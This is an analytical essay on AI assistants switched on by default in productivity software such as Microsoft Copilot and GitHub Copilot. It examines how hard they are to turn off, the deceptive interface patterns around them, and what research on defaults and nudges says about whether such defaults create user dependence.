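# Default AI assistance in productivity software: effects on user autonomy and reliance

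## What would it mean for software to manufacture dependence?

Makers of office software now build AI assistants into programs for email, documents, spreadsheets, meetings and code. The assistants draft text, summarise long threads, suggest formulas and complete code. They are often switched on by default, and sometimes offer suggestions before the user asks. Critics worry that people come to rely on them in ways they would not have chosen, and then find it hard to stop. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how people behave and partly on what exactly they are worried about.

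A worker who opened an Excel spreadsheet in May 2026 might have found a button she had not asked for floating over the cells in the bottom-right corner. It opened Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and until recently it had been in the ribbon, the strip of tools along the top of the window. When one user asked how to get rid of the button, a forum moderator for Microsoft (2026) replied that it was there by design and that users apparently could not disable it. Windows Central's *Microsoft admits forcing the floating Copilot button on Office users* includes a complaint from another user, who took screenshots for validation and found the button on top of the data. Later that month, in *Shaping Copilot across Word, Excel, and PowerPoint for the flow of work*, Microsoft promised an option to move the button back to the ribbon and reported that engagement with Copilot had gone up.

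The complaints are compatible with the rise in use. Some workers may have discovered a tool they were glad to have, while others may have clicked the button because it was in front of them and then kept clicking it. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms.

### Defaults and other ways of steering

A **default** is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. If a mail program shows suggested replies before the user has changed any settings, suggested replies are on by default. Such a feature is **opt-out**, meaning it stays on until someone turns it off. An **opt-in** feature is off until someone turns it on, as when a meeting program takes notes only after the host presses a button. Designers can also avoid setting a default by requiring an **active choice**, in which the user must pick an option before going on. For example, a code editor might ask at first launch whether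 to complete lines automatically and open no file until the user answers.

**Choice architecture** is how options are arranged and presented, including where a button sits, which answer comes first and what the label says. A **nudge** is a change in choice architecture that steers people without banning options or changing prices much. Moving the Copilot button from the ribbon onto the page was a nudge. **Sludge** is friction, such as extra steps, that makes it harder for people to get what they want. For someone who wants no assistant anywhere, having to turn it off separately in every program on every computer is sludge. A **deceptive pattern**, or dark pattern, is an interface design that misleads, pressures or obstructs users against their own interests. An example is a pop-up with a large, bright "Continue with AI" button and a pale grey "Not now" that brings the same pop-up back the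 next day. Philosophers dispute where steering becomes manipulation, and a design can irritate many people without deceiving them.

**Inertia** means keeping a setting because of inattention or the effort of changing it, rather than out of preference. For example, a man might dislike the summaries at the top of his inbox and have been meaning for months to turn them off. From the outside, he looks the same as a colleague who enjoys reading them every day.

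### Five settings and two choosers

"On by default" is a loose phrase. It can refer to at least five settings.

1. *Installation*: whether the program contains the assistant at all. An assistant built into a word processor arrives with the word processor, or with an update, and the user never decides to install it.
2. *Visibility*: where the assistant appears and how prominently. On its support page Microsoft explains that removing the Copilot icon from the ribbon does not turn Copilot off, since the user can still reach it through the shortcut menu.
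3. *Activity*: whether the assistant works when someone calls on it. In the desktop versions of Word and Excel a checkbox labelled "Enable Copilot" controls this, separately for each program and each device.
4. *Initiative*: whether help comes before a request. **On-demand assistance** is help that software gives only when the user asks, like a chat pane that stays empty until she types. **Proactive assistance** is help that software offers or carries out without being asked, like the grey text that completes a programmer's line. The suggested edits in Microsoft's *New Copilot entry points, smart suggestions, and keyboard-first design* lie somewhere between: they appear when the user hovers over the button, before she has asked for anything in particular.
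5. *Data access*: what the assistant may read. Microsoft (2026) describes a layer of Copilot, Work IQ, that draws on a person's emails, files, chats and meetings.

A company can change one of these settings without changing the others. For example, the option to put the Copilot button back in the ribbon changed only its visibility. A company can also tie settings together. In versions of Word without the checkbox, a user can still turn Copilot off by withdrawing permission for the software to analyse her content, but she also loses suggested replies in Outlook, text predictions in Word and automatic image descriptions. The assurance that "you can always turn it off" may therefore hold for one setting, while turning off another means losing other features. Similarly, a trial that compares proactive with on-demand help tests initiative, so its result may not apply to a change in visibility,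 such as a brighter icon.

Microsoft's checkbox instructions cover people who sign in with personal accounts, but at work an administrator usually chooses first. *Updated UI for Copilot Chat entry point* (2025), Microsoft's notice to the administrators who manage software for employers, announced the button's move into the document, together with suggested prompts. The feature would remain on for eligible users unless an administrator changed the setting that "pins" Copilot Chat in the programs. At Purdue University, *How to Remove Copilot from Microsoft 365 Apps* directs staff to submit a ticket to their support team so that an administrator can add their account to a group for which the pin is off. The change can take 24 hours to take effect, and in the meantime employees adjust their own settings in each program.

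Inertia can therefore affect both the administrator's choice and the employee's. The vendor sets a default for the administrator, who may leave it alone because she is busy, and it then becomes the default for thousands of employees. She may also have reasons that the employees do not share, such as security or licences already paid for. An employer is entitled to decide a good deal about the tools its staff use. But if an employee has to file a support ticket to remove an assistant, the fact that she has kept it is weak evidence that she wants it, and a complaint about the setting may belong with the employer as much as with the vendor.

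### Reliance, overreliance, dependence, addiction

**Reliance** is using an assistant's help or output to do a task, whether or not that is wise. A programmer who accepts a suggested function and checks it has relied on the assistant, and has probably saved time.

**Overreliance** is relying on an assistant when doing so makes the result worse or its drawbacks outweigh what it saves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behavior rather than a feeling. For example, a programmer overrelies when she accepts code with a security hole that she had the knowledge to catch. Much research counts following wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the traditional view. But a person who agrees with the machine may have reached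 the same answer on her own, so a newer measure records her answer before she sees the advice and checks whether she switches.

Both measures need a right answer, and much office work, such as writing an apology to a colleague, has none. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with AI companions, where a threshold based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much emotional support is too much. It looks instead at the character of the use, for instance whether it has become compulsive or exclusive. For office software, the second half of the definition, about cost, can also be applied without a right answer, because a faultless AI-drafted email can still take longer to prompt, read and correct than it would have taken to write.

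**Dependence** builds up over time. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses the word broadly, to mean that a tool has become part of someone's routine because it is useful, and does not treat that as a problem in itself. The charge against default assistants needs a narrower sense, namely reliance that has become hard to give up because skill, confidence or alternatives have shrunk. The programmer is dependent in this sense if after two years she can no longer write the function unaided, or if she still can but her team has stopped maintaining its documentation because everyone asks the assistant. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, dependence and overreliance can occur separately. A user may accept one bad suggestion and never use the tool again, or may depend on an assistant that is nearly always right.

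Addiction is a separate concept, involving compulsive use, impaired control and persistence despite harm. When de Souza Santos and colleagues asked 119 software practitioners about a day without their AI tools, 45 expected slower or harder work and 35 expected little or no effect; one would go back to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The tick-box answers were more alarming, with more than half of the respondents reporting many of the listed addiction-related behaviours often or very often. The researchers give more weight to the written comments, which seldom described a loss of control. That seems fair, though the questionnaire was not statistically validated and the sample does not represent the profession. The survey is better evidence that the concepts differ than of how common any of them is.

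**Manufactured dependence** is dependence that a product's design causes and that an informed user would not endorse. The first condition is causal and has some precedent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) cites research that traces compulsive use of earlier technologies to their design as well as to the people who use them. The second condition is a value judgement that rests on an idea of autonomy.

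### Two senses of autonomy

In research on human-computer interaction, "autonomy" and "agency" can mean the feeling of being in control, actual influence over events, or outcomes that fit a person's values. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) found these meanings in a review of 161 papers, only 58 of which gave an explicit definition. Two of these meanings matter most for defaults.

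Autonomy can mean feeling in control, as when someone presses a button and feels that they caused the result, or it can mean acting on reasons one would endorse. Philosophers have mostly worked on the second sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces. Accounts of autonomy usually require competence, such as the capacity for rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, often understood as the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme and adds agency, the opportunity and freedom to carry out one's choices. It also acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for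 people's interactions with AI.

People can feel in control when they are not. In two experiments in Bennett and colleagues' review, electrical stimulation moved participants' muscles before they could react themselves, and delaying the stimulation slightly made them feel more responsible for the movement. Similarly, a writer who accepts or rejects each suggested sentence may feel in charge of a letter whose argument she would never have made. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, gave higher than usual approval to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval in the moment is therefore poor evidence of autonomy in the second sense, although the study looked at consumer chats rather than productivity software, and the worst cases were concentrated in personal matters.

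Conversely, a manager who has an assistant sort her mail and never checks the sorting exercises no hour-to-hour control over it, but she would defend the arrangement if asked. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't count deference, or even the loss of a skill, as disempowering in itself. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where she wants.

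Endorsement also has a well-known problem. If an influence can distort what a person wants, it can also distort her later approval of what she wants, and appealing to a still higher approval raises the same problem again. A worker who has used an assistant for a year may sincerely endorse it because she no longer remembers working without it. Some philosophers respond by adding conditions on how the approval came about. For software, this suggests that the people asked whether they endorse a tool should know what it does to their work and skills, and should have recently spent some time without it.

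### The charge in four links

The claim that a default manufactures dependence can now be taken apart.

1. The default raises use. More people use the assistant, or use it more often, than would if they had to switch it on themselves.
2. The use persists through inertia. People keep the setting because changing it takes attention or effort, and not because they prefer it.
3. Exposure raises later use beyond its benefit. Having had the help, people turn to it even for tasks where it saves nothing or makes the result worse.
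4. Ability or alternatives shrink. After a while people do worse without the assistant than they would have done had they never had it, or the colleagues, documents and older tools they once used are no longer there.

The first and fourth links together would establish that a default had caused dependence, but not that anyone had a grievance, since people might knowingly accept the trade-off. The second and third links bear on whether there is a grievance, because they describe use that the user's own preferences and interests do not explain. Evidence for one link does not automatically support another. For example, finding that office workers leave a setting alone may be strong evidence for the first link, but it is not evidence for the fourth.

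Heavy use alone establishes none of these links. Microsoft reports that Copilot use rose by 27% in Word, 33% in Excel and 43% in PowerPoint after the new button arrived. The figures compare May 8–12, 2026 with May 1–5, and the company cautions that they may not indicate a long-term trend. The earlier period also includes May Day, a public holiday in many countries, so some of the increase may be people returning to work. Even if the button caused the whole increase, that would support only the first link. It would not show whether people kept using Copilot out of inertia, whether they benefited from it, or whether they could still write a paragraph or build a chart on their own.

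Spell-check, the obvious comparison, is on by default in most word processors. Hardly anyone turns it off, and some people surely spell worse for having it, but few of them would want it removed even if they knew this. Calculators have probably slowed everyone's mental arithmetic, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this troubles us little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. They think language models differ because the models are less reliable and because the skills at stake, such as writing and judgement, are used in so many other tasks. The reliability gap shrinks as models improve, but the skills at stake remain just as broad, so even a perfectly reliable assistant could leave someone unable to judge an argument without it.

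Light use does not rule out dependence. A manager who opens the assistant only four times a year, to write her staff's performance reviews, will not stand out in any usage statistics, but she may still be unable to write a review herself.

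## How is AI assistance switched on in office software, and how hard is it to switch off?

Much of the record for 2025 and 2026 consists of notices to administrators, which few of the affected users will have read. Most of the record comes from Microsoft, through its office programs and GitHub, its platform for storing and sharing code.

### Microsoft's rollouts

Microsoft (2025) first told administrators about the automatic installation of its Microsoft 365 Copilot app in a notice of September 12. The app is a separate program installed on Windows computers that already have the desktop versions of Word, Excel and related programs. Installation began but then stopped, apparently in March 2026. According to the latest version of the notice, dated June 15, 2026, it was to resume and run from mid-June to mid-July. The app would appear without any action by employees, and administrators who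 did not want it would have to opt out. Customers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were exempt.

This changed installation, one of the five settings. The news site Windows Latest points out that blocking Copilot's features inside Word or Excel does not stop the app from being installed. To prevent that, an administrator has to find a different setting, four levels down in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin centre. She also has to know that the plan is active again. Microsoft revised the notice five times, including three times in June 2026, so someone who decided in May that the matter was closed would have had to check again. Microsoft's message centre shows only the current version of the notice.

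Microsoft gives no reason in the notice for exempting Europe, but the exemption shows that the company can ship its office programs without installing the app automatically. It also allows a rough comparison. If Copilot use rose faster outside Europe than inside it after mid-June, the installation default would be one possible explanation, along with differences in language, price and law.

SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing an organisation's documents and internal web pages, was due to change at about the same time. Copilot in SharePoint had been opt-in. Its setting was "NoSites", and an administrator who wanted the assistant had to change it. According to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites*, Microsoft planned to start changing the setting to "AllSites" in mid-June 2026. Copilot would then become active, and employees with a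 Copilot licence would see a floating button in the lower-right corner of their pages, document libraries and lists. Copilot would still be able to open only what the employee herself may open.

In the blog, system engineer Tobias Asböck advised administrators who wanted to keep Copilot off to run the command that sets the value to "NoSites", even though it was already "NoSites". Microsoft planned to switch Copilot on where administrators had left that value untouched, but had undertaken to honour existing opt-outs. This again raises the problem of telling inertia from preference, because an administrator who had decided against Copilot and one who had never heard of it could have the same value. Re-entering it presumably marks it as a decision. Asböck still did not trust the rollout and suggested setting a reminder to check the value in mid-June.

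Microsoft had made a smaller change in March to Copilot in Viva Glint, its employee survey software. Survey managers could previously switch Copilot on or off for each survey programme and each role, and central administrators had a separate control. On January 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove the survey managers' controls and turn Copilot on at that level for every customer. Central administrators can still restrict Copilot for particular users or groups, though Microsoft encourages them to leave it on for everyone. A survey manager who had switched Copilot off for a sensitive survey would now have to ask a central administrator to restrict it.

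### GitHub and the unconfigured setting

GitHub Copilot, GitHub's assistant for programmers, is a different product from the Copilot in Word. Its customers are often large enterprises that contain several "organisations", each with its own administrator. As of November 2025, features were meant to stay restricted until the enterprise's administrator explicitly enabled them or delegated the decision to the organisations (GitHub, 2025). GitHub had just fixed a fault that sometimes let organisations switch on features before the enterprise had made a decision about them.

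Within a year, GitHub had reversed how it treated settings that administrators left unconfigured. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), published on July 29, announced that newly released AI models would be on by default, after 28 days in which administrators could object. Enforcement began on August 26. On September 24, GitHub extended this approach to features. According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), any eligible feature still unconfigured on October 22 would follow a new general policy, which would be set to "Enabled" by default. An administrator could change it to "Disabled" or "Let organizations decide".

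For an opt-out, this one is considerate. GitHub gave four weeks' notice, promised to leave explicit decisions alone and kept unfinished "preview" features opt-in. It also added a banner showing how many policies an administrator had yet to configure, but the banner appears in the policy settings, where an administrator who has forgotten about them is unlikely to see it. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, the consultancy Convective's advice to its clients, identifies a problem with delegating. If the enterprise lets its organisations decide and they do nothing, their unconfigured settings follow the default. A feature could then come on without anyone at either level having chosen it.

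The October change mostly concerned activity, but it also affected data access through the policy on MCP servers, which are connectors that let Copilot reach tools and data outside the code. Convective calls this the setting with the most reach and would never leave it to a default.

GitHub still requires customers to opt in to some AI models. When it added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it left the model off for business customers until an administrator turned it on, because the model requires data retention (GitHub, 2026). Models with openly downloadable weights are also off by default. GitHub therefore has a working opt-in procedure in the same menus, and uses it where a customer's data would fall outside its usual retention agreement.

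GitHub wrote in *Global model policy generally available* (2026) that it was evaluating whether to replace the model policy's default with an active choice, so that every setting would be intentional rather than inferred. The features policy, announced four weeks later, still applies a default where no one has made a choice.

### Who can say no, and in how many steps

An administrator who hears of a change in time can usually reverse it with one setting. The employee's own controls are more scattered.

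| Change | Settings affected | Who can reverse it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot app, June–July 2026 | Installation | Administrator | One setting, four levels down in the admin centre |
| Copilot in SharePoint, from mid-June 2026 | Visibility, activity | SharePoint administrator | Two typed commands |
| Copilot in Viva Glint, March 2026 | Visibility, activity | Central administrator | One settings page |
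| New models in GitHub Copilot, August 2026 | Activity | Enterprise or organisation administrator | One policy, or one model at a time |
| Unconfigured GitHub Copilot features, October 2026 | Activity, data access | Enterprise or organisation administrator | One policy, or one feature at a time |
| Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote | Activity | Each user | A checkbox and a restart, for each program on each computer |

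For the setting in the last row, someone who uses all four programs on a work desktop and a home laptop has to clear a checkbox and restart the program eight times. Outlook has its own switch in a different menu, and when Windows Latest reviewed the options, Microsoft had no date for adding one to the older "classic" Outlook for Windows. People who pay for the software themselves may be able to move to a "Classic" subscription without Copilot, but Microsoft offers it only in some regions and for some accounts, and they have to start cancelling their current plan to find out whether they can get it.

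GitHub's controls are simpler and more flexible. According to its documentation, an administrator can switch off the model policy for the whole enterprise, switch it off only for organisations with stricter rules, or keep it and block individual models. The instructions do not mention individual programmers, so they benefit from the small number of steps only if an administrator takes them.

### The makers' reasons

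Microsoft told administrators that it installs the Copilot app automatically to simplify access and make sure that people can easily discover tools that will make them more productive. People do overlook useful features, and an employee cannot ask for an assistant she has never heard of. But she could learn about it from a single message or a line in a menu, without the assistant being active or reading her files.

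The other common reason is simpler administration. Microsoft described the two sets of controls in Viva Glint as unnecessary friction, and GitHub wanted to spare administrators from turning on each new model by hand. In both cases most of the saving comes from having a single control, whether it starts on or off. An administrator who wants every new model could set GitHub's policy to "Enabled" once, so shipping it that way saves her only one step. It also turns on new models for administrators who would never have got round to changing the setting and for those who would have refused had they noticed.

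A third reason for leaving a feature on by default is to avoid disrupting people who already use it. GitHub (2025) gave this reason when it introduced the first administrator control over agent mode, in which Copilot works through a programming task in several steps. Agent mode had already been on for all users, so GitHub set the new control to "Enabled". That was sensible for teams already using agent mode, but the same argument applies to any feature released before its off switch. A company can release a feature without first deciding whether it should be on by default, then justify leaving it on by citing the people who would miss it.

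### Retreats

Microsoft also made concessions in 2026. It first promised to let users move the floating Copilot button back to the ribbon. Then, from early July, meeting organisers with the right licence could turn off Copilot, the meeting agent Facilitator and the Intelligent Recap summary in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major Teams AI U-turn following user revolt*, presented the Teams change as a response to a backlash. On the same day, Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*, presented it as a simplification of the controls. Both may be right, since people often object to controls because they are hard to use.

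In October Microsoft added a switch for Copilot and Facilitator that presenters as well as organisers can use during a meeting. Asböck (2026), in *New Meeting AI toggle to control Copilot and Facilitator in Microsoft Teams*, expected it to give people more flexibility in sensitive meetings. In November Microsoft separated Recap from Copilot. Topedia Blog's *Intelligent Recap in Teams can now stay off* (2026) explains that people with a premium Copilot licence can now use Copilot in a meeting without also starting a recap. This removes a real piece of sludge for those who want the assistant but not the recap.

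These controls are available to people who hold licences and run meetings. An ordinary attendee who does not want an assistant to summarise her remarks still has to ask the organiser to turn it off, perhaps in front of her manager.

Some changes that look like Microsoft scaling back Copilot only simplify it. *Microsoft will remove the Copilot shortcut from the Teams chat list* (Endicott, September 2026) reported that the shortcut had opened a stripped-down version of Copilot, and that Microsoft was removing it as part of a wider effort to tidy up the tool's many versions. Users would still have the assistant. The concessions also did not mark a general change of direction. Microsoft introduced the Teams controls in July 2026, during the same weeks it had scheduled for installing the Copilot app on computers whose owners had not asked for it.

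### Ninety screenshots

Notices to administrators contain little about what employees see on screen. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents what users see. The three researchers, who study human-computer interaction in France, noticed AI buttons multiplying in their everyday software in early 2024 and spent four months collecting examples from that September. They saved what they came across themselves and on social media, asked colleagues, friends and family, and posted open calls on Mastodon, a social network, from an account with just over 1,000 followers. They kept only features that the maker labelled as AI, in software that had previously worked without generative AI. This left 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 applications, including products of Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe.

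The researchers together sorted the examples into clusters and gave each cluster tags such as "takes up space", "magic" and "unremovable". Once they had settled on the tags, they applied them to the whole collection to check that they could recognise each strategy reliably. They then compared the strategies with a published classification of deceptive patterns, Colin Gray and colleagues' *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (2024). The ontology, or organised vocabulary, runs from broad strategies, such as obstruction, down to particular tricks. Gray and colleagues meant it to give researchers and lawmakers a shared language.

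The simplest strategy was to make AI features prominent. They took up nearly a third of the toolbar in Notion, a program for notes and databases. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, the menu bar, a tooltip and a prompt, and again whenever the user selected text. In Google Keep, a note-taking program, the floating button that normally holds the main action opened an AI feature. Gray and colleagues use the term "visual prominence" for a pattern in which something distracting competes with what the user came to do. When the invitation keeps returning, the pattern is "nagging". In Photoshop, for example, closing a pop-up about generative AI brought up a tooltip about the same feature.

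Apps also gave AI features advantages that similar features lacked. Snapchat's chatbot stayed permanently at the top of the list of conversations, while chats with human friends moved down if nobody wrote in them. Beignon and colleagues classify this as "false hierarchy", which means giving one option prominence over others that should be its equals.

Another strategy was to interfere with other uses of the software. In Notion, users could open the AI assistant by accident by pressing the space bar, whereas other commands required a slash. Google Docs and Slack, a workplace chat program, showed banners for their AI features, and such banners generally took at least one click to dismiss. On the French search engine Qwant, people had to scroll past a large AI answer to reach the ordinary results. These designs fit the pattern called "adding steps", a category of obstruction that researchers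 had previously applied mostly to privacy settings.

Activation by default corresponds to "bad defaults", settings that work against the user's interests. The exercise-tracking app Strava introduced AI comments on people's activities without a way to turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and viewers could stop it only one video at a time. New databases in Notion came with an AI summary field that users could "ignore" but, unlike the other fields, could not "delete". Other services, including Google Play, let users refuse only temporarily, with buttons that offered something like "maybe later" instead of "no".

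The remaining strategies concern how an interface presents its AI. The most common icon for an AI feature was a spark, often set against a mauve gradient, and Beignon and colleagues argue that this magical imagery distracts from how the feature works and how well. Qwant called its AI answer a "flash" response, though it appeared long after the ordinary results. Names such as Copilot and Companion present the software as an eager colleague. The researchers connect both the magical imagery and the portrayal of software as a friendly colleague with "emotional or sensory manipulation". They also connect the latter with "cuteness", Gray and colleagues' term for designs that make people trust a robot more than they should.

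This last match is the weakest. A spark icon may make a product look better, but advertising has always done that, and the icon doesn't change the user's options. Comparisons within a single program are more convincing because the program's ordinary features provide a standard of fair treatment. Notion had a working "delete" command but withheld it from the AI field, and Snapchat made only one exception to its rule for ordering conversations, for its AI chatbot.

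The collection cannot show that makers push AI harder than other new features, because the researchers gathered only AI features. It also cannot show how common any strategy is, because it is a convenience sample, weighted towards mostly American software that the team and their contacts happened to use. The researchers therefore give no counts or percentages. Part of the collection was out of date by the time they submitted the paper. They did not study how users reacted, so claims about effects on behaviour need other evidence. They also draw no conclusion about the makers' intentions, and allow that some designers may have wanted to make AI accessible to new people.

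Beignon and colleagues object to generative AI because of the electricity, water and minerals it consumes. They count AI defaults as bad partly because wider use harms the environment, and so in the long run harms users and everyone else. A reader who thinks the environmental harm is small can accept every description in the study and still reject the label "bad default". The researchers also object to companies enforcing adoption on users who cannot easily leave. They say that the patterns are not deceptive in the usual sense, because people know that they are using AI and do not find an unwanted purchase on their card.

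Gray and colleagues' terms are useful for describing the later rollouts, even without the environmental premise. The button floating over a spreadsheet's data is an example of visual prominence, and the eight checkboxes on two computers are an example of adding steps. GitHub's October policy has very little of either, since it gives four weeks' notice and has a single control. The only remaining objection is that "Enabled" may be a bad default, which depends on what administrators and programmers would have chosen if GitHub had asked them.

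## How strongly do defaults and deceptive patterns steer people?

Most research on the strength of defaults concerns pensions, organ donation and shopping. The closest experiments in software concern search engines and cookie banners. None of them tested an AI assistant, but they are relevant to the first two claims made against default AI assistants, that a default raises use and that the use persists through inertia.

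### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, distinguish three mechanisms by which defaults influence people, drawn from earlier work by Isaac Dinner and colleagues. The first is endorsement, in which people read a default as advice from whoever set it. An accountant who finds AI summaries switched on in her mail program may suppose that her IT department tried them and approved. The second is ease, since keeping a default takes no effort. Someone who would have to clear eight checkboxes to turn off Copilot may leave it on. The third is endowment, in which people compare the alternatives with what they already have, and mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A programmer whose editor has completed her lines since her first day at work would feel she was giving something up by turning completion off.

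These mechanisms give users different grounds for complaint. A user who keeps a setting because she takes it for good advice has a grievance only if the advice was bad or served someone else, but one who keeps it because changing it is a nuisance may have no view of its merits. Users may also reject the advice a default implies. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them, so an employee who suspects Microsoft of padding its usage figures may switch Copilot off on principle.

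Endowment, the tendency to value what one already has, need not favour the software's maker. When Copilot appears on SharePoint pages that people have used for years, they are used to having the pages without it, while new recruits have only seen them with it. If endowment matters here, new staff should be more likely than existing staff to keep the default, at least for the first few months.

### How large the effect is

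The best-known field study, *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, used the records of a large American company that changed its retirement savings plan in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Among employees with similarly short tenure, participation was about 37% under the old rule and 86% under the new one.

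Madrian and Shea also looked at how much people saved. The company automatically contributed 3% of employees' pay to a cautious money market fund. Many of the automatically enrolled employees kept both the rate and the fund, although few of those hired earlier had chosen that combination. The default brought in people who might never have got round to saving, but it also kept many of them at a rate that few people choose for themselves. Similarly, a default assistant might introduce someone to a tool she likes but leave her with data-access settings she would never have chosen.

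Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. On average, the defaults moved the average choice by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary (Cohen's d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

For a feature that is either on or off, the effect is easier to grasp in percentage points. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out version raised uptake by an average of 27.24 points. The rise that a given d represents depends on the starting uptake. Under the arcsine transformation, which Jachimowicz and colleagues used to calculate d for these datasets, a d of 0.68 corresponds to a rise from 33% to 67%, from 5% to 29%, or from 1% to 18%. A feature that almost nobody would switch on can therefore gain fewer points from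 a default but still have eighteen times as many users.

Results varied widely around the average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets and an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero in ten. In the other two, the opt-out version reduced uptake. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the spread. Sample sizes ranged from 51 to 41,952 people, out of 73,675 in total.

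Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to explain the variation. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices, which presumably include choices about office software, and apparently weaker effects on environmental ones. Two trained coders also rated how much each study's design was likely to engage the three mechanisms of endorsement, endowment and ease. Effects were larger in studies rated higher on endorsement or endowment, but ease made no measurable difference.

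These studies don't show that a vendor can hide the off switch without consequence, because the ease of opting out hardly varied among them. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast them with Chile, which went from letting people refuse organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement. The coders were also guessing what participants were thinking from descriptions of the studies. Ease mattered a good deal in the cookie-banner experiments described below, which varied it directly.

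### The dispute over publication bias

Journals prefer striking results, and researchers often don't write up the rest, so the average effect in published studies can be much larger than the true effect. Researchers have argued for years about this bias in studies of nudges, which include defaults.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues published *The effectiveness of nudging*, which pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on defaults, reminders, menu layouts and other nudges. They reported an average effect of d = 0.43. They also found signs of publication bias and calculated that correcting for it might lower the average to 0.31 or even 0.08, but they based their conclusions on the uncorrected figure.

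Two replies appeared in the same journal that July. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three corrections to the same data and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged several models of publication bias, weighted by how well each fitted the data, and got 0.04. Keeping only the most precise estimate from each study raised this to 0.11, with weak evidence that the average effect was above zero.

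In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) analysed trials by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. The units shared the results of every trial they had run, including unpublished trials, whose results a correction for publication bias can only estimate. After exclusions, the data covered 126 randomised trials with over 23 million participants. The average nudge in these trials raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals.

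The academic trials were far smaller, with a median of 484 people in each treatment group against 10,006 for the nudge units. A small trial can detect only a large effect, so if journals publish mainly significant results, the small trials they publish will tend to overestimate the effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten of their trials that found no significant result. In the 2022 version of their paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. The nudge units relied more on letters and emails, while the academics more often dealt with people in person or changed how a choice was laid out.

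More recent work has not settled the argument. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, a post on his blog about workplace data, summarised a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The small positive average effect of nudges was no longer distinguishable from zero after correction, and the researchers found no circumstances in which nudges reliably did better. Most of the 14 meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality, so combining them may not have added much information.

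*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) uses Mertens and colleagues' data to model p-hacking alongside selective publication. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. It seems to have made the published average more accurate. That average is 0.53, but it would have been 0.96 with selective publication alone. A likely reason is that p-hacking gets small effects published, slightly inflated, when they would otherwise have gone unpublished. By the paper's estimate, p-hacking undid 54% of the bias. If so, the true average would be around 0.17, which is above most of the corrected figures and well below the headline figure.

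*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 post on the blog Replication Index, disputes the near-zero averages. Of the published effects, 91% are positive. The models that correct for publication bias assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a near-zero average implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. Using only positive results and allowing for some selection, the blog estimates an average effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

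The point about symmetry is good, but the new average is less useful than it looks. The positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive average, even if the whole distribution is centred on zero, and a designer choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance which half hers will fall in.

Perhaps these studies should not be averaged at all. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up some of the most extreme studies in the collection. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta on days when portions were 50% larger. One of the original researchers replied that the study had not involved a nudge. An average that includes both this study and one of text messages telling teenagers to go to bed gives little information about either, however it is corrected.

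### What survives for defaults

Defaults fare better than other nudges in the dispute, but there is less evidence for this than it first appears. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their scepticism. DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from their main analysis to keep the remaining nudges comparable, and wrote that such changes tend to have larger effects. Both teams cite the same meta-analysis for this, by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so neither independently confirms its finding.

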